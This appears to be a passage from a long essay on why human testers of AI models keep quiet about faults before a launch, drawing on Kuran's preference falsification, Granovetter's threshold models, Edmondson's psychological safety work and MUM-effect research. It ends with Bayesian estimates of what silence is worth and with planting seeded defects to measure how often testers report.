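The same reasoning applies to a large dogfooding round. Suppose a tester values the repair of a fault at 1,000 units, and reporting it would cause her 5 units of awkwardness with the colleague who built the feature. If her report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the fault fixed, its expected benefit is only 0.1 units, so she stays silent even though she cares 200 times as much about the repair as about the awkwardness.

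The tester then has only the value of being honest to weigh against her reputation. The value people place on honesty explains why they don't all change sides as soon as it would benefit them. Kuran argues that the Shah of Iran's firmest supporters stayed with him longest, some of them at great risk, because they would have found it hardest to pretend to oppose him. By the same logic, a launch team can expect to hear from the testers with the strongest objections first. It may never hear the mild objections, even if almost everybody has one.

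### The point at which a tester speaks

Let x be a tester's private opinion of a model, from 0 (ready for release) to 1 (certainly not ready). In public she can approve or object. S is the share of her colleagues who publicly object. Kuran writes F(S) for the reputational benefit of objecting and f(1 − S) for that of approving. Each benefit grows with the share of colleagues who take the same position, because a larger group offers more company and support. N is the value of honesty, which rises as her public statement gets closer to her private opinion.

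Objecting is worth F(S) + N(x) to her, and approving is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x). She therefore objects when

N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − S) − F(S).

The left side is what she gains in honesty by objecting, and the right side is what she loses in reputation. As more colleagues object, the right side shrinks. Her threshold is the value of S at which the two sides are equal.

Suppose a tester who objects loses 10 units of reputation if nobody else has objected, and 10/(k + 1) units if k colleagues already have, because the manager's annoyance is spread over more people. A tester who gains 12 units from honesty will object even if nobody else has. One who gains 6 will wait for one colleague to object, which reduces the loss to 5. One who gains 4 will wait for two, which reduces it to 3.3.

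Kuran also assumes that everyone picks a side, since in his model people who take a middle position get no reputational benefit. That may be true of political parties, which tend to punish independent minds, but it doesn't describe offices well. A tester can write that an AI model feels "slightly off" without annoying anyone. So testers may often falsify their preferences by writing vague reports, which the two-way choice in Kuran's formula doesn't account for.

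### Ten testers

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) explained riots using each person's threshold, the number or share of other people who must join before that person does. He took thresholds as given and worked out what happens when people with different thresholds watch one another. Kuran later gave an account of where the thresholds come from when people are hiding an opinion.

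Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100, but the same mechanism works with ten testers. Suppose all ten have found the same fault and dislike it, but each will report it only after a certain number of colleagues have. These thresholds range from 0 to 9, with one tester at each. The tester with a threshold of 0 reports first. The second sees one report and adds hers, the third sees two and adds another, and so on until all ten have reported.

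If the second tester's threshold is 2 instead of 1, they will report only after two other testers have. The first tester still reports, but none of the other nine is willing to be second, so the launch team gets one report.

A small change can cause this. With the figures above, the second tester's threshold rises from 1 to 2 if her gain from honesty falls from 5.2 units to 4.8, perhaps because she is slightly less sure that the fault matters. The team's average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of reports drops from ten to one. A manager comparing the two teams would probably conclude that one hated the model and the other had one unreasonable tester, even though all twenty people dislike the same fault.

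Real thresholds seldom form such a neat ladder, so Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city whose thresholds are evenly spread. About 51 percent of these crowds produce one rioter or none. The same kind of calculation works for teams of ten in which each tester is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 9:

| Reports from a team of ten | Share of teams |
|---|---|
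| None | 35% |
| One | 13% |
| Two to nine | 28% |
| All ten | 24% |

These teams come from the same workforce, and all their members dislike the same fault. A manager who sees only one team's feedback can't tell how much of it is due to who happened to be on the team.

Friendships can also change the result. Granovetter looks at what happens when a friend's example counts twice as much as a stranger's. In the team that produced one report, suppose one of the two testers with a threshold of 2 is a friend of the first reporter. She counts his report as two, so she reports as well. There are now two reports, which is enough for the other tester with a threshold of 2, and the rest follow until all ten have reported.

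All of this requires testers to see each other's reports. If reports go into private tickets, testers can't see that any colleague has reported, and only the one with a threshold of 0 files anything. The two teams then look the same, with one report each. Granovetter describes a similar problem with family planning, where women who adopt it may keep quiet, so others who would have followed them don't know that enough women have gone first.

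People are also less consistent than the ten testers. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act after it. In groups of 100 and 1,000, this inconsistency made the results more predictable, because someone who acted early by chance could fill a gap that would otherwise have stopped everyone with a higher threshold.

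Groups of ten stayed unpredictable. Even after 100 rounds, the share of members who joined had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across groups, compared with 27 when everyone followed their threshold exactly. Many test teams have about ten members, and few get 100 rounds before a launch. Macy and Evtushenko advise leaders of small groups to make sure everyone turns up, especially those willing to go first.

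### Complaints that arrive after the release

When the press attacks a new model, criticising it becomes safer for everyone in the company at once. Testers who were waiting for two or even nine colleagues to complain first can all speak up at the same time. If many had been hiding doubts, Kuran's theory predicts that complaints will suddenly increase.

But the flood could have other causes. Some testers may have noticed nothing until they read in the newspapers what to look for. Others may have liked the model and now think it wise to say they never did. Kuran expects such falsification too. He writes that after a revolution people backdate their loss of faith in the old regime and the risks they took in opposing it. He also notes that after elections, more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did. A tester who says in March that she had doubts in January may be telling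 the truth, but she no longer risks anything by saying so.

Honest testers can also misremember. Kuran cites experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated what they had known beforehand and what others could have known. Training reduced the error but did not remove it. Kuran admires Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution partly because Tocqueville relied almost entirely on documents from before 1789, such as minutes of meetings and confidential government files. For the same reason, a review of a launch should use records from before the launch to establish when doubts arose, not the number of complaints afterwards.

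### How withheld observations change minds

A tester who says she is happy to ship a model will usually leave out any of its answers that worried her, because mentioning them would make her approval hard to believe. Leaving them out is called knowledge falsification, and it affects what her colleagues believe as well as what they say.

Suppose another tester sees the model give one alarming answer. She thinks it equally likely that the answer came from a common fault or was a one-off. If the fault is common, each of her nine colleagues has a 60 percent chance of seeing it, but none of them has mentioned it. If she assumes that anyone who saw it would speak up, she will decide that the answer was a one-off, because the chance that all nine missed a common fault is 0.4 to the ninth power, or about 1 in 3,800.

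If colleagues who meet the fault mention it only one time in ten, there is a 57 percent chance that all nine say nothing even when the fault is common. Their silence should therefore lower her estimate of the probability that the fault is common from 50 percent to only 36 percent. Her mistake was to overestimate how candid her colleagues were.

She now sincerely believes that the model is fine, and would say so in a secret ballot. Because other people did not speak up, she no longer recognises the defect. She also stops mentioning the alarming answer, so the next tester has one more colleague whose silence seems reassuring.

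Kuran describes a slower version of this in whole societies. If people treat an opinion as "unthinkable", meaning that anyone who holds it seems uncivil or immoral, later generations may never come across it, and it becomes "unthought". People may also give up an opinion because it is unpleasant to hold one that everyone around them finds stupid or offensive. Something similar could happen within months in a test team if new testers learn what counts as a fault from a list of known issues. If earlier testers never listed the model's habit of lecturing users, new ones may assume it is intended.

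This should happen less where testers can rely on their own experience. Someone who has watched a model invent a legal case doesn't need colleagues to confirm it, but she has to learn from them how often it happens and whether anyone else thinks it matters.

### From mass politics to small teams

Kuran could leave the outcome out of his formula because he was writing about millions of people. Rasmusen objects that in small groups people know their speeches and votes may decide the matter. To allow for this, let p be the chance that a report gets the fault fixed, B the value of the repair to the tester, E her gain from honesty and C the cost to her reputation. She reports when

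p × B + E > C.

The chance p that speaking up would lead to a repair was close to zero for one of the 80,000 people trying out Bard, but it might be 1 in 10 for one of ten experts doing a vibe check. A repair worth 1,000 units then adds 100 units to the expected benefit of speaking up, far more than the 5 units of awkwardness. Small expert teams should therefore be more outspoken than Kuran's citizens, which fits how OpenAI's tone team behaved.

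Counting on this would be rash, though, because p depends on how managers respond. The Google ethics staff who came to think speaking up was futile had in effect lowered their estimate of p. If managers overrule expert testers often enough, the testers end up in much the same position as Kuran's citizens. Anonymity only reduces C, so it does little for a tester whose p is too low.

Hierarchy matters more in a company than in Kuran's formula. Kuran lets some people count for more than others, such as a lieutenant in the capital compared with a peasant in a remote region, but he assumes that nobody outside the leadership has much weight. In a team of ten, one manager may control most of the rewards and punishments. Eight engineers could object to the model's tone without making it any safer for the ninth, who is waiting to see what the manager thinks and cares less about how many colleagues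 have objected. If the manager says she dislikes the tone too, everyone can speak.

Test teams also meet repeatedly, whereas a revolution happens once. Testers remember whether the last person to object was thanked or got a reputation for whining, and they adjust. Granovetter warns that a person's threshold depends on the situation. A tester who reports billing bugs without hesitation may wait for five colleagues to speak before criticising the chief executive's favourite feature. Revolutions offer little guidance on how strongly managers' reactions affect what staff say, so that question needs studies of workplaces.

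In an experiment closer to the scale of a test team, Duffy and Lafky (2021) rewarded participants both for expressing their true preference and for conforming. Participants could keep publicly supporting the old majority opinion after most of them had privately changed their minds, because they didn't know that the others had too. How soon and how fast the group switched depended on how the rewards for conformity compared with those for honesty.

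Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, ran a vote at the University of California, Berkeley, on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. Making the votes public nearly doubled abstention and reduced support for the stigmatised option. Missing answers therefore matter to a launch team, because the people who skip an awkward question may differ from those who answer it. The experiment did not involve a boss or a career, so it is evidence that social pressure can silence people, but it does not show how strong the effect is at an AI company.

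### What would count against the theory

Nobody can observe private preferences directly, which makes the theory easy to abuse. After the event, someone can explain any feedback by claiming that testers who complained had low thresholds for speaking up and those who said nothing had high ones, even if the team simply liked the model.

To test the theory, a company has to say in advance what it expects to find. Several results would count against falsification as the reason for a team's silence:

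- Testers give the same verdict in secret as they do under their own names, however tense the office may be.
- They leave harmless bugs unreported as often as equally serious, politically awkward ones. The reporting form or the deadline is then a more likely culprit.
- The penalty disappears and nothing changes. For example, a director who hated criticism leaves, and the next model gets no more reports than the last one, though it has similar faults.

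Testers can be afraid without watching one another, so cascades have to be tested for separately. Granovetter says his model is of little interest where most people would act even if no one else did, or would never act. If testers are just as likely to report a fault when five colleagues have gone on record about it as when none have, the example of the ten testers doesn't describe them.

Thresholds are hard to measure in advance, but people's past behaviour gives some idea of them. Granovetter describes David Dozier's study of 23 Korean villages, which used records of when each woman first used family planning. Dozier worked out how thresholds related to women's characteristics in 18 villages, then used this to predict what happened in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in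 thresholds, but became far better once they explained slightly more than half. Granovetter urges caution, because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics beforehand.

A company could try something similar with the order in which its testers report faults over many rounds, but it would have to allow for testers who report a fault late only because they saw it late.

In his review of Kuran's book, Sunstein argues that the split between private and public preferences is too crude, and that what people say in public may be what they believe on reflection. Suppose a tester finds it irritating when a model refuses to discuss drug doses, but thinks the refusal is right. She might complain about it on a secret form and defend it in a meeting, and what she said in the meeting would better reflect her judgement. When testers' secret and public answers differ, it is therefore worth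 asking why before assuming that the secret answer is the honest one.

### Conformity and groupthink

Some testers agree with their colleagues because they trust them. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which lines were the same length after several actors had given a plainly wrong answer. Rasmusen reports that the real subjects copied the wrong answer in 32 percent of cases. Some may have falsified their answers to avoid looking odd, while others may have begun to doubt what they saw.

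Rasmusen criticises Kuran for paying too little attention to people who go along with others because they think the others know more. His example is a group of diners in a Korean restaurant who let one person choose the dishes because she knows the food. A tester who drops a complaint about a chemistry answer after a chemist calls it correct is also deferring to someone who knows more, and is probably right to. But if the chemist only skimmed the answer and six others defer to the chemist, all seven approvals depend on one careless reading.

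People can also conform because they are mistaken about what is normal. *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (Ross and Wang, 2025) uses this mistake to distinguish pluralistic ignorance from preference falsification. In classic cases of pluralistic ignorance, people want to fit in but are wrong about what others do, whereas in preference falsification they expect others to punish them for what they say.

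Ross and Wang argue that preference falsification can collapse suddenly once people see that others share their views, while pluralistic ignorance tends to fade slowly. Binge drinking among American students, for example, declined slowly while their estimates of how much other students drank became somewhat more accurate. So if a team's complaints jump within an hour of a senior engineer's objection, that looks more like falsification, although some of the team may simply trust the engineer.

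The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for what happens when a close-knit group wants agreement so much that it stops examining the alternatives. Groupthink overlaps with Kuran's theory, because Janis counted self-censorship and pressure on dissenters among its symptoms. But Janis expected the most trouble in groups whose members like and admire each other, while the penalties Kuran describes can also silence people who dislike their colleagues. Janis's groups also tend to convince themselves, and members who are convinced have no private doubts to hide.

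Asking each tester for a verdict three times would separate most of these explanations. Testers would answer secretly before any discussion, secretly again after it, and then under their own names.

| Explanation | Secret, before discussion | Secret, after discussion | Named, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | Objects | Objects | Approves |
| Trust in colleagues' judgement | Objects | Approves | Approves |
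| An assumption the whole team already shares | Approves | Approves | Approves |

A tester who likes the model for good reasons would also approve all three times, so three approvals could mean either that the model is good or that it has a fault everyone on the team considers normal.

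## What workplace research shows about speaking up

In Kuran's theory, a crowd punishes dissent, but a tester usually worries about one manager. Researchers have studied how employees speak up to managers for about thirty years, mostly in hospitals, factories and software projects. Few have looked at AI companies, and many relied on questionnaires, so their results can only suggest what may happen in a test team.

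### Better-led wards with more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital wards with good leaders and good working relationships to make fewer medication errors. She compared eight wards at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting each ward daily and collecting confidential written reports. Of the 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists who received a survey about their ward, 159 returned it.

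The investigators counted between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Contrary to what Edmondson expected, the counts were higher on wards where staff thought the nurse manager was a good coach. The correlation was .74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. She attributed this to staff on the better-led wards being more willing to let others see their mistakes.

She had further evidence for this. Good coaching had a correlation of .79 with errors that came to light only because somebody volunteered them, but only .31 with errors that also showed up in the charts. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the survey or the error counts, observed and interviewed staff on each ward and ranked the wards by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the error counts closely, with one ward clearly out of place. On the most authoritarian ward, a nurse who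 had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

The study covered only eight wards, so a correlation of .74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to .95, and the gap between .79 and .31 could easily be chance. Edmondson also says that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. The study therefore gives a good reason not to treat a count of reported errors as an error rate, but it is weaker evidence that good managers caused the difference.

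### Reading a bug tracker

The same problem affects bug trackers. Suppose a team encounters 60 faults a month under one manager and reports 20 percent of them, filing 12 tickets. Under the next manager, the model has improved and the team encounters only 40 faults a month, but it reports 60 percent of them, filing 24 tickets. A director looking at the tracker will see tickets double and may conclude that the model is getting worse.

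To find out whether the testers or the model changed, the company needs a count of faults that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them, like the counts from chart reviews in the hospitals. A reviewer could read a random sample of test conversations each month and count the faults, whether or not the testers complained. If tickets double while the sample shows about as many faults as before, the testers have probably become more candid or more attentive. If the faults in the sample double too, the model has probably got worse. The reviewer has to keep the same standard from month to month, and the company should allow for changes in how many hours people spent testing.

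Faults that nobody has a reason to hide are also useful for comparison. Edmondson found no link between a ward's leadership and harmful drug reactions that involved no human error. In a test version of an assistant, the nearest equivalent is a crash that the software logs automatically. If crashes per hour stay level while complaints about the assistant's political answers triple, one likely explanation is that testers have become more candid, though an update that affected only those answers could produce the same pattern.

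A company that praises teams for having few open bugs gives their managers a reason to prefer that testers not report problems. If two teams test the same model for the same number of hours and one files a quarter as many tickets, the company should talk to that team before praising it.

### Whether a team feels safe

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) names the idea behind the hospital result "psychological safety" and tests it on a larger scale. The term means a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as asking for help or admitting an error. Edmondson distinguishes it from closeness, since close groups are prone to groupthink.

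She studied 51 teams at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. Most were departmental teams in sales, manufacturing and support. The teams' 427 members rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and described how often their team sought feedback, discussed errors and tried to improve its work. Another 135 people outside the teams, mostly managers who received their work, also rated them.

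Teams that felt safer reported more of this learning behaviour, with a correlation of .80. Since the same people answered both sets of questions, some of that correlation may only reflect cheerful teams rating everything highly. When the outsiders rated the learning instead, the correlation fell to .60, which is still strong. The outsiders also gave higher performance ratings to teams that reported more learning.

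Edmondson's interviews show how much teams in one company can differ, which a company-wide average would hide. Members of the Stain Team, which finished furniture parts, would ask colleagues from outside the team to inspect a part without telling them what the concern was. AI testers could do the same by giving a colleague a prompt and asking what they think of the answer. On the Publications Team, a long-standing member said that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

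Edmondson surveyed the teams only once, so she couldn't tell whether psychological safety led to learning or whether teams that did well came to feel safe. She also acknowledged that her data could not fully separate psychological safety from trust.

Later research suggests that the link holds beyond one furniture company. *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension* (Frazier et al., 2017) pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Psychological safety was associated with more information sharing and learning. But many of the original studies also asked the same people about both their safety and their behaviour, and pooling studies does not remove a weakness they share.

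Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*, found that very high levels of psychological safety went with worse performance on routine tasks, and that holding the team jointly accountable reduced the problem. Much of model testing is routine, such as running two hundred prompts in six languages and recording the answers, and a tester who feels entirely comfortable may skip the dull ones. Making testers nervous would be a mistake, because somebody can check whether they ran the prompts and still not punish anyone for what they reported.

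In *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025) explain that psychological safety doesn't mean being nice or getting one's way, in reply to critics who say it makes teams soft. A tester can feel safe saying that a launch should wait and still lose the argument. This is fair as a definition, but a tester who loses every argument may stop speaking up even if doing so still feels safe.

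### Keeping quiet about bad news

People hold back bad news even when they have no boss to fear. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes their 1970 experiment, in which participants thought they were there to compare deodorants. They overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home for either very good or very bad news. When Lester walked in, nine people in the good-news group gave him the full message immediately, compared with two in the bad-news group. The bad-news group was more likely to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was.

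None of these participants had caused the bad news, and Lester had no power over their careers. Researchers disagree about why people in that position hesitate. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give a test-taker the results of a test. Participants delivered bad results more slowly than good ones when they thought the test-taker could see them, but just as quickly when they thought they were out of sight. This suggests that people hesitate partly to avoid looking callous.

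Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found more evidence of concern for the other person. He asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and the friend then asked about it. Among the 309 students in the analysis, average reluctance to share the mark was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame. However, the students only imagined the conversation, and people may care more about upsetting a close friend than a product director.

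An older field test, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, examined whether people also hold back bad news from strangers. Researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. People returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders had little to fear from the addressees, so fear probably doesn't explain the difference.

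Protection from punishment won't help a tester who stays quiet out of kindness. Suppose she knows that an engineer has spent four months on the assistant's new voice, and she finds the voice patronising. A promise that nobody will retaliate doesn't address her worry that the engineer will be miserable. The engineer would probably help more by asking her for the three worst answers she had heard.

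Uncertainty about whose job it is to pass on bad news also seems to matter. In 1986 Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility. According to The Decision Lab, employees who trusted their supervisors were less likely to filter or distort the information they passed upward, and those who were unsure of their role distorted more. A tester whose instructions mention only "bugs" may reasonably wonder whether a complaint about company policy counts as one.

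### Bad news in software projects

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, applied this research to failing software projects. Their work belongs to a line of experiments that divides the decision to report a problem into three steps. Someone who knows about the problem judges whether it ought to be reported, then whether reporting it is their responsibility, and then whether they are willing to do it.

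Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly. People who thought the bad news ought to come out still felt more responsible for reporting it, at least to somebody inside the organisation. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, whereas in 2001 they had been less reluctant. A manager who tells everyone they have a duty to report may therefore make people feel more responsible without hearing any more from them.

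Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, asked students to imagine finding a serious fault in one part of a software system. Some read that an outside supplier had built that part, and others that they were responsible for it themselves. The students were more willing to report the fault if they could blame the supplier. Similarly, a tester may readily report a fault in a model licensed from another company but say less about one in a system prompt she wrote herself.

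Students who read that the deadline was close were more likely to think the problem ought to be reported, which made them somewhat more willing to report it.

However, the same may not hold before every AI launch. In the experiment, prompt reporting could save the delivery date, whereas a tester who reports a fault the week before a launch may delay it.

Kuran's theory leaves open how much the manager matters. Park and Keil (2009) come closest to addressing this in *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*. They asked students to imagine finding a bug that nobody else on the project knew about, and varied three things: whether the company had formal ways to send criticism upwards, whether the manager welcomed bad news, and whether the top managers resembled the student in ethnicity, age and gender. All three affected whether speaking up seemed worthwhile and safe. The manager's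 attitude had an estimated effect of .48, compared with .18 for resemblance to the top managers and .14 for the formal arrangements.

This suggests that a new feedback form will do little for a team whose manager sulks at criticism. But the students were told explicitly how the manager reacted, while real testers have to infer it from a raised eyebrow or from what happened to the last person who complained. The students also only predicted what they would do.

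A project's failure may have little to do with team members' reluctance to speak up. HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, barely worked when it opened in October 2013. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts that a consulting firm had given a clear warning in late March and that some senior White House officials heard about its report in April. Some lawmakers say that Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. The warning had already reached people above the programmers and their managers, so it isn't clear that more courage among junior staff would have helped.

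### The rules employees carry with them

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 employees, 85 percent of whom remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The concerns included a colleague's or supervisor's competence, the way the organisation worked, and company policies. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a bad light, for example as a complainer. About a quarter thought speaking up would be futile. One interviewee had been told to "shut up" after raising a concern about some policies, and felt unable to risk the job by going further.

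The 85 percent figure counts people who had ever kept quiet, so it doesn't measure how often they did, and 40 people can't represent a whole workforce. The interviews are more useful as a list of subjects that employees find hard to raise. A test team could check its bug tracker against that list. If the tracker contains hundreds of complaints about formatting and none about a policy or a senior person's idea, testers may be avoiding those two subjects.

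Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the beliefs that make such subjects seem risky. They began with interviews with 190 people at a large technology company and followed these with surveys elsewhere. Five unspoken rules emerged:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped to create.
- Don't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
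- Don't embarrass the boss in front of other people.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

The rule about solid data is a particular problem for hands-on testing, because a tester's most useful contribution may be a feeling that nobody has measured yet. OpenAI's testers broke this rule when they said that the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. A tester who followed it would have waited for the numbers, which were good and wouldn't have supported her concern. The rule about embarrassment matters in launch meetings, where a director may ask for objections in front of twenty people. If the feature was the director's idea, a tester who objects breaks at least two of the rules.

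People seem to bring these rules from earlier jobs and other experience of authority, and those who held them more strongly were more likely to stay silent. A manager who has never punished anyone may therefore still have a quiet team, which is a reason to be careful about treating silence as proof of bullying. A friendly manager also can't assume that staff know she is different, and may have to ask for criticism repeatedly before anyone believes she wants it.

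### Fear at Nokia

The best-known account of fear inside a technology company is Vuori and Huy's (2016) *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*. It draws on 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts to explain how Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones, lost the smartphone market between 2005 and 2010.

A study of Nokia found that managers at different levels were afraid of different things. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, so they pressed for new phones quickly. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom had fierce tempers, and worried about their own standing. They kept quiet about how far behind the Symbian operating system was, or promised more than their teams could deliver. Top managers then believed the software was in better shape than it was and asked for more. Top managers also did not tell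 middle managers how seriously they took the outside threat, so the people building the phones underestimated it.

An AI company that declares a "code red" over a competitor could fall into the same pattern. Executives worried about the rival would press for a release date, team leaders would hear that the date was not negotiable, and testers' doubts would become milder each time somebody summarised them. Executives might get better information if they said openly what they feared and what they would give up to avoid it. A team leader who knows the company would accept a two-week delay to fix a serious fault has less reason to hide such a fault.

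Vuori and Huy interviewed people after Nokia's famous failure, when former managers had good reason to blame the atmosphere or one another. They studied only Nokia, so they could not compare it with a successful company whose managers were equally afraid. Nokia also had an ageing operating system and strong new competitors, and it might have failed even if everyone had been candid. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how bad news went unreported than of how much this harmed the company.

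### Fear and futility

Testers may stay silent because they fear that reporting a fault will hurt them or because they think it will change nothing, and a company has to respond differently to each reason. In the condition for reporting from Kuran's theory, p × B + E > C, fear raises C, what the tester expects to lose by reporting, and a sense of futility lowers p, the chance that a report gets the fault fixed.

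Suppose two testers each value a repair at 100 units, gain 1 unit from being honest, and lose 3 units in effort by filling out the report form. The frightened tester thinks a report has a 10 percent chance of leading to a repair, but expects to lose 17 units of reputation by filing it. Her expected benefit is 11 units and her expected loss is 20, so she stays silent. The discouraged tester expects to lose only 2 units of reputation, but thinks a report has a 1 percent chance of leading to a repair. He also stays silent, because his expected benefit is 2 units and his expected loss is 5.

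An anonymous form protects the tester's reputation. The frightened tester now reports, because 11 is more than 3, but the discouraged one still doesn't, because 2 is less than 3. If the company instead convinces the discouraged tester that it fixes one reported fault in ten, he reports, because 11 is more than 5. This doesn't change the frightened tester's decision, because he already believed it.

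Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) argue in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* that voice, which means offering ideas and concerns, and silence, which means deliberately withholding them, are not opposite ends of one scale. A tester who files twenty tickets a week about formatting may still be withholding her opinion that the model mocks religious users. Sherf and colleagues pooled earlier studies and collected new survey data. They found that the belief that one can make a difference was more closely linked to voice than to silence, while psychological safety was more closely linked to silence. Silence was also more closely linked to burnout than voice was.

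If they are right, the number of tickets is a poor test of whether a team has become less afraid. After a manager stops punishing criticism, testers might file as many tickets as before but include the ones they would once have kept to themselves. To see that change, the company would have to look at what the tickets are about or ask people what they have held back. These findings are again mostly correlations, so they don't show whether feeling safe reduces silence or whether people who hold little back come to feel safe.

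It is also unclear whether fear or futility is the more common reason for staying silent. The 40 employees in the 2003 interviews mentioned various fears more often than futility. In Park and Keil's experiment, students' decisions about reporting the bug depended more on whether they thought it would be worth the effort than on whether they thought it could be dangerous. But the students had no real job to lose, so danger was bound to seem less important to them.

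People also keep quiet about problems because they are busy and take pride in coping. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson saw this when they studied nurses at nine hospitals. The 26 nurses Tucker observed ran into problems such as missing supplies or information almost once an hour. They worked around 93 percent of these problems without telling anyone who might have removed the cause. AI testers do much the same when they rephrase a prompt until the assistant gives an acceptable response.

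| What a tester might say | Likely reason | What should help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My manager wrote that policy." | Fear | Someone outside the reporting line receives the report | A list of recent fixes |
| "I told them in March." | Futility | A reply that gives a date for the fix or a reason for refusing | Anonymity |
| "She worked so hard on it." | Kindness | The colleague asks for the worst examples | A promise not to retaliate |
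| "I just rephrase the prompt." | Workload | A way to report in a few seconds | A speech about courage |

Measures that make testers less afraid to speak up can also make speaking up seem more futile. If a report is anonymous, a manager can't write back to its author, who may conclude that nobody read it. Managers can avoid this by posting the answer where every tester can see it, even if the answer is a refusal. A tester who reads "We are launching anyway, because the fix would take three weeks and the fault affects few users" at least learns that somebody weighed the report, and colleagues who have seen the fault more often than that have a reason to say so.

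## Measuring what testers think but do not report

A launch team that receives no fault reports has good evidence that the model is sound if its testers report most of the faults they find, but almost no evidence if they report very few. A company can run experiments to estimate what share of faults its testers report, and it can poll them in ways that make honest answers safer.

### What silence is worth

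Suppose 50 people test a model that may have a habit of lecturing users about politics. Before the test, the launch team thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model has this fault. If it does, each tester has a 20 percent chance of seeing it, and testers who see it report it 30 percent of the time. Each tester then has a 6 percent chance of reporting it (0.2 × 0.3), and the chance that none of the 50 do is 0.94 to the 50th power, or about 4.5 percent. If the model doesn't have the fault, there will certainly be no reports.

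Bayes' rule turns these figures into the probability that the fault exists although nobody has reported it:

P(fault | silence) = π(1 − mr)^N / [π(1 − mr)^N + 1 − π],

where π is the probability before the test, m the chance that a tester meets the fault, r the reporting rate and N the number of testers. Here that is 0.045/1.045, or about 4 percent, so the team can be fairly confident.

Now suppose the fault is awkward to mention and testers report it only 2 percent of the time. Even if the fault exists, there is an 82 percent chance that no tester would report it, so their silence lowers the probability that it exists only from 50 to 45 percent. The company would need about 770 such testers, all silent, to be as confident that the fault is absent as it was with 50 candid ones.

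The formula treats testers as independent, which they often aren't. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated bets on company forecasts. Neighbouring testers may likewise share prompts and workarounds, and they often share a manager. Suppose every tester's reporting rate is 30 percent, or 2 percent if the director has been snapping at people, and the launch team can't tell which. Silence then leaves a 30 percent probability that the fault exists. If the team put the average reporting rate of 16 percent into the formula, it would calculate that probability as 16 percent and be too confident that the fault was absent.

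The calculation also assumes that nobody reports a fault that isn't there. Mistaken reports don't change the evidential value of silence if they are equally common with and without the fault, but they do affect how to interpret a single report. Suppose each tester has a 0.5 percent chance of sending a report by mistake. One report from the candid team lowers the probability of the fault from 50 to 38 percent, because a real fault would have produced about three. One report from the reticent team raises it to 60 percent. In practice, it is better to check a report by rerunning the prompt than to rely on this calculation.

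### Planting faults on purpose

A company can measure the reporting rate by putting known faults, called seeded defects, into a test version. It can then search the logs for the testers who encountered each fault and count how many reported it.

Some of the faults should be awkward to report and the others neutral, but both kinds should be equally easy to see. For example, the assistant might end some answers with an irrelevant sentence praising a brand of kettle, and others with one of the same length praising the chief executive. To check that the faults are equally noticeable, the company can show the answers to outsiders with no stake in the product and ask what looks odd. If they notice the kettle sentence much more often than the one about the chief executive, the company needs to revise the pair.

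Suppose a company plants ten neutral faults and ten awkward ones, and the logs show that ten of its 50 testers met each fault. Eight of the neutral faults get at least one report, but only two of the awkward ones do. The chance that nobody reports an awkward fault like these is therefore about 80 percent. If the company initially saw a 50 percent chance that such a fault existed, the lack of reports lowers that chance only to 44 percent (0.8/1.8). For a neutral fault, the chance falls to 17 percent (0.2/1.2). This calculation doesn't require testers to be independent, because the planted faults went through the same group of colleagues as the real ones.

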